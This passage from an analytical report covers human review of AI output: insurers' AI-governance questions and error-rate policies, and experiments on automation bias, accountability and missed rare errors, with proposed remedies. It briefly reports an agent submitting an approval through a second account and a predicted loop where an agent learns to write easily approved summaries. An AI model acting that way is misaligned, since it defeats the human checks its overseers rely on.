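Insurers seem more likely to encourage review through their questions than through policy wording. The Lloyd's Market Association's sample questions cover how a firm checks AI outputs for accuracy, how it trains staff, and whether it tells third parties when AI helped produce advice. In a post for the law firm Slaughter and May, Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan write that underwriters have begun asking about "human-in-the-loop protocols" and that firms with strong controls are likely to get better prices and terms. The post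 gives no figures for the discount. CSIS reports that Beazley's underwriters already ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of coverage.

A firm that tells its insurer a person reviews everything has a reason to keep that person, because a false statement could put its cover at risk. But insurers can't easily check whether the statement is true. CSIS quotes a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, which found that insurers were "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collected little data about it.

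An approval log might not show whether a person approved the work, either. At Bashi AI, the log would have shown an approval from a second account, but not that an agent had submitted that approval.

Agents acting through a person's account could also complicate a cyber insurance claim. Fenwick says cyber policies have so far been the most stable source of cover for AI risks. But some define a "user" as an employee or contractor, and CSIS describes advice warning security chiefs that policies with this definition might not cover a rogue agent's actions.

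Cyber insurance gives reason to doubt that insurers' questions alone will improve behavior. CSIS summarizes research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover more than on security. The insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. An insurer that demanded proof of careful AI review could lose customers to one that only asked them to tick a box.

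### Insuring the AI's error rate

Some insurers cover AI mistakes directly. Munich Re has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. As CSIS describes it, the insurer and the customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate for a particular use of AI, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Munich Re also insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that the insurer itself evaluated.

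This is the clearest case of an insurer accepting measured performance, because the payout depends on the error rate, not on whether anyone signed off. A firm that keeps a reviewer only because it doesn't trust its own estimate of that rate could use such a policy instead.

The firm in the earlier example knows only that between one item in 500 and one in 50 contains a $2,000 error, and it plans for one in 50. With a reviewer who catches 30% of errors, it expects to spend $10 an item on the review and $28 on the errors the reviewer misses, or $38 in total. If an insurer agreed to pay the full loss from any errors above a rate of one in 500, the firm could drop the reviewer and expect to pay $4 an item for errors up to that rate, plus the premium. This would be cheaper than keeping the reviewer at any premium under $34 an item. An insurer that had tested the tool and found an error rate near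 one in 500 could probably charge much less.

Both sides would still need a way to find the errors, perhaps by having experts recheck a random sample. The policy would also pay only money, so it couldn't restore the months a patient lost to a missed cancer or exempt an engineering firm from the seal requirement on a bridge design.

Other insurers check different things or very little. Armilla covers underperformance, invented information and some regulatory violations, with limits up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. Testudo covers companies that use other firms' generative AI, including injuries and financial losses that the AI's output causes, and promised to avoid "invasive, time-consuming audits". That makes its policy easier to buy, but Testudo will know less about how often a customer's AI is wrong. AXA XL's AI endorsement, by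 contrast, covers only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. CSIS thinks such companies are easier to insure because the insurer can examine how they built and tested the system.

These products are still small compared with the ordinary policies that insurers are changing. Rosanes reports that contractors could not buy a standalone policy from a state-licensed insurer to replace the cover they were losing.

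Big "I" reports that analysts at Insuraviews, which tracks insurers' filings, expect two types of exclusion. Some would exclude AI completely, while others would restore cover for AI use that a firm discloses and can have audited. A firm could qualify for that cover without human sign-off if insurers accept test results and system logs as evidence. If insurers require a named reviewer's approval, firms would have an insurance reason to keep human review, as many people believe they already do.

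## Experiments on whether accountable reviewers catch errors

Courts, licensing boards and insurers often assume that people check more carefully if they may have to answer for the result. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s, in a few cases with people working with a machine that sometimes gave wrong advice. Accountability can help, but much depends on what people expect to answer for, and rare errors are still hard to find.

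### A simulated cockpit

In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues ran experiments for NASA on a computer task that resembled flying an airliner. Skitka's *Automation* describes a version in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the right button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid made mistakes, but said the gauges and map were always right.

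The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions.

The students with the aid underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. They still scored higher overall than the students without an aid, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 instead of 84. As with mammograms, a machine can improve the overall result while making people worse at catching its mistakes.

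Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, then used this kind of task to test accountability. They told some students that they would later have to justify one of four things: their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, their speed, or how well they tracked the target. A comparison group had nothing to justify. Students who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias than the comparison group, but those who expected to justify their speed or tracking did not.

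People seem to put their effort into whatever they expect someone to ask about. If a manager counts how many reviews a programmer finishes, the programmer is accountable for speed, even if the approval is supposed to certify the code.

The results for professionals were less encouraging. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported a similar experiment with airline pilots in *Automation Bias*. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this came from a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. Like the American audit partners whose names went on a public form, the pilots may also have already had enough reasons to be careful.

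*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) reports a clearer result from 52 students in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than students whose aid was right 80% of the time, but accountability removed the difference. Even the better aid was wrong one time in five, so the result is weak evidence about people checking an AI that is wrong once in 500.

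Adding a second person, another common safeguard, didn't help in Skitka's simulator. Two-person crews made both kinds of error about as often as people working alone.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, the student experiments by Skitka's and Bliss's teams. Most accountability experiments were short and had an authority figure present, and nobody knew how long the effect of accountability lasted. A professional signer, by contrast, may review work every day for years, usually with nobody watching.

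### Thinking harder or defending yourself

Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves. It also helps if they don't know their audience's views, and if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how people reach their decisions.

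Those conditions are demanding. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." People who know what their audience wants tend to shift their views towards it, and those who have already committed to a position put most of their effort into explaining why they were right.

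Many signers are in one of these positions. A junior programmer usually knows that the team wants the change merged, and Cigna's medical directors could see that their employer saved money on each denial. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had already signed and filed their brief when the court asked about the invented cases, and they defended the citations. The threat of punishment can make someone read more carefully before signing, but afterward it gives them a reason to hide a mistake.

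Who asks for the explanation also matters. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountable managers, gives the example of an advertising agency, where the research staff are likely to favour numbers and the creative staff personal judgment. Managers from each group who have to justify a decision may rely more on what their own colleagues find acceptable than on the most accurate information. A reviewer who answers only to the team that wrote the code may do the same.

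Organisations also have to choose between judging how reviewers work and judging how things turn out. Lerner and Tetlock's review favours judging how they work. Tetlock and Mellers explain in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that judging people by outcomes can punish them for bad luck and encourage them to manipulate the measured results. Managers at the food company Heinz, for example, earned bonuses for rising profits and produced the increases partly by changing when they shipped goods. But judging the process can become a ritual in which people try to look rigorous. BF Borgers's audit files, for example, recorded planning meetings and reviews that never happened.

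In September 2021 a journal retracted a 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues that had supported a popular idea, that signing a form makes people honest. The paper claimed that people report more truthfully if they sign at the top, before filling in the form, than at the bottom. One of its experiments used the mileage that customers reported to a car insurer. In 2020 the same researchers and two others reported that they couldn't reproduce the effect. A year later the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. The mileages were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, whereas real drivers' mileages cluster around typical values.

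### Rare errors are easier to miss

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals on long watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in equal steps. Twelve times every half hour, it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of these double jumps in the first half hour, and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three.

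In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better machines can make this problem worse. Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask that operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator gets less practice and so is less prepared for the difficult cases that remain. The operator also has to stay alert while almost nothing happens until a difficult case arrives.

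In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured how often people miss an item when it rarely appears. Volunteers searched images of overlapping objects for a tool, a little like screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

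In a 2007 paper, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for rare targets become more willing to answer "nothing there" when in doubt, but no worse at telling a target from a harmless object. This is partly sensible, because a doubtful shape is much less likely to be a weapon if almost no bags contain one, and answering this way also reduces false alarms. But it means that telling people to try harder may not help much.

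All of these tasks are visual. A programmer or lawyer has to read and reason, so the size of the effect could be quite different for them, but the direction is probably the same because they also learn from experience how often a search finds anything.

Here is an invented example of 10,000 items that a person reviews for five minutes each, which takes 833 hours:

| Errors before review | Share caught | Caught | Missed | Review time per catch |
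|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 20 | 70% | 350 | 150 | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 500 | 30% | 6 | 14 | 139 hours |

With the better machine, 14 errors get through instead of 150, but the reviewer adds very little. If an hour of review costs $100, each error the reviewer catches costs about $240 with the worse machine and $13,900 with the better one.

Most of this increase comes from having fewer errors to find. If reviewers still caught 70% of errors at the lower error rate, each catch would take about 60 hours. The assumed fall to 30% is steeper than the fall in Wolfe's picture experiment, but fairly close to the drop among the Nottingham mammogram readers when they used AI.

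The example also leaves out the harm reviewers can do. If they wrongly "correct" one sound item in 1,000, they introduce about ten errors in the second case, more than the six they fix. Whether the review is still worthwhile would depend on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### People checking AI-generated work

In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) ran six experiments with 1,370 people in total. In the first, participants played marketing staff and accepted or rejected four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two of the posts contradicted the client's instructions, for instance by saying the shop was open around the clock. One group had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The other group only had to do a basic check, and no manager would look at the posts.

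People who felt less accountable reported being more complacent, and more complacent people were more likely to accept the wrong posts. Le and Kunz conclude that weak accountability is the main cause of complacency, but their evidence doesn't establish that, because they analyzed how accountable people felt rather than which group they were in. A conscientious person may both feel accountable and check carefully. Apart from its link with complacency, feeling accountable had no significant effect on whether people accepted the wrong posts.

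The effect also looks small. The two sets of instructions changed how accountable people felt by only 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. The paper's estimates imply that a change of that size would, through complacency, alter the odds of accepting the round-the-clock post by about 7%.

The later experiments suggest that accountability might matter more in demanding work and in teams. Its link with complacency was strongest when people had a complicated task and a heavy workload. In another scenario, complacent people were less willing to check when the job was part of a team effort, perhaps because they expected somebody else to check.

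Le and Kunz also compared people judged on following the company's procedure with people judged on the result. More complacent people were more likely to accept a faulty AI-written letter in the first group, but not in the second. This seems to conflict with Lerner and Tetlock's preference for judging the process. One possible reason is that anyone could find the mistake by comparing the letter with the diagnostic report, so luck played little part. Judging people by results would be less fair for a bridge defect that takes ten years to appear.

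A larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Some had to correct the errors they flagged, while others only had to flag them. Requiring corrections led people to accept more wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably, so choosing sceptical reviewers may help. However, an employer that wants work approved quickly may prefer reviewers who are less sceptical.

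Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take Bainbridge's argument further in their August position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who only approve an agent's work get less practice at the skills they need to judge it. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write summaries that are easy to approve.

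Mitchell and colleagues predicted the feedback loop but didn't observe it or run an experiment. Some evidence on lost skills comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies done without AI at Polish hospitals before and after the hospitals began using it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between patients or changes in workload could explain some of the fall.

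### Testing the remedies

Planting known errors among the real ones has some of the best experimental support. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. Short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback did work. People then did better when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. Mackworth had also found that immediate feedback prevented the usual decline in detection over time.

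Suppose the firm with one error in 500 adds 180 items with planted errors to its 10,000, which raises the error rate to about one in 50. The extra items take 15 hours to review. If the planting raised the catch rate from 30% to 60%, reviewers would find 12 real errors instead of 6. That improvement is a guess, but the firm could check it by measuring the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. With 180 planted errors, this would estimate the catch rate to within about seven percentage points, which an override rate can't do.

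Before the work took effect, the firm would have to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results in performance reviews. Reviewers might then learn to look for the kind of mistake the firm usually plants.

Asking people to make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer also helps. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found that wrong advice harmed people's decisions more when they saw it before giving their own answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach on 199 people, along with making them wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing an explanation, but people gave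 the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

However, the reviewer has to do the whole job, so the AI saves little time. This may be acceptable for a mammogram, which takes under a minute to read, and jurors seem to see radiologists who work this way as more careful. Doing the whole job is impractical for a large software change, but before opening the change, a reviewer could at least write down what it should do and how it might fail.

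Showing reviewers the AI's reasoning takes fewer resources but is less reliable. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, explanations help mainly when following them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a real incentive to scrutinise the output.

The case for limiting how many items each reviewer checks rests more on arithmetic than on direct tests. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They were told that university rules required a human check. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops weren't designed to measure how many errors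 participants caught.

Better evidence that time matters is that patent examiners granted more weak patents when they had fewer hours per application. Mackworth also found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the usual decline. But none of these studies tested a cap on how much AI output a person may approve, so they can't show where to set one.

Checking only a sample can catch more errors than checking everything, if the firm can tell which items are likely to contain errors. Suppose the firm in the example picks the 1,000 riskiest items and has people review each for 15 minutes, catching 90% of the errors in them. This takes 250 hours instead of 833. If those items contain half of the 20 errors, reviewers catch nine instead of six. They catch more than the full review if the riskiest tenth of the items contains more than a third of the errors.

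Some AI systems can sort cases at least that well. In the Norwegian mammogram study, nearly all the cancers found at screening were in the 30% of exams that AI rated high-risk. If the sorting is poor, the sample will miss most errors. The firm should therefore also check some items at random, which catches few errors but shows what the risk rating misses.

The evidence on reviewers' power to refuse is indirect. *Bias in the Loop* shows that people accept more errors when rejecting them takes extra work, and Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that reviewers who know their boss wants approval will lean towards approving. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the work and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, but they don't measure the effect of either change.

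A firm could plant errors in work sent for review to test whether reviewers let more through when they lack the authority to stop a release. It would randomly assign reviewers to two groups and give both the same work and deadline. In one group, a reviewer's refusal would stop the release, while in the other, the manager responsible for meeting the deadline could overrule it. If the second group let more of the planted errors through, the difference would show the firm how many additional errors resulted from the reviewers' lack of authority.
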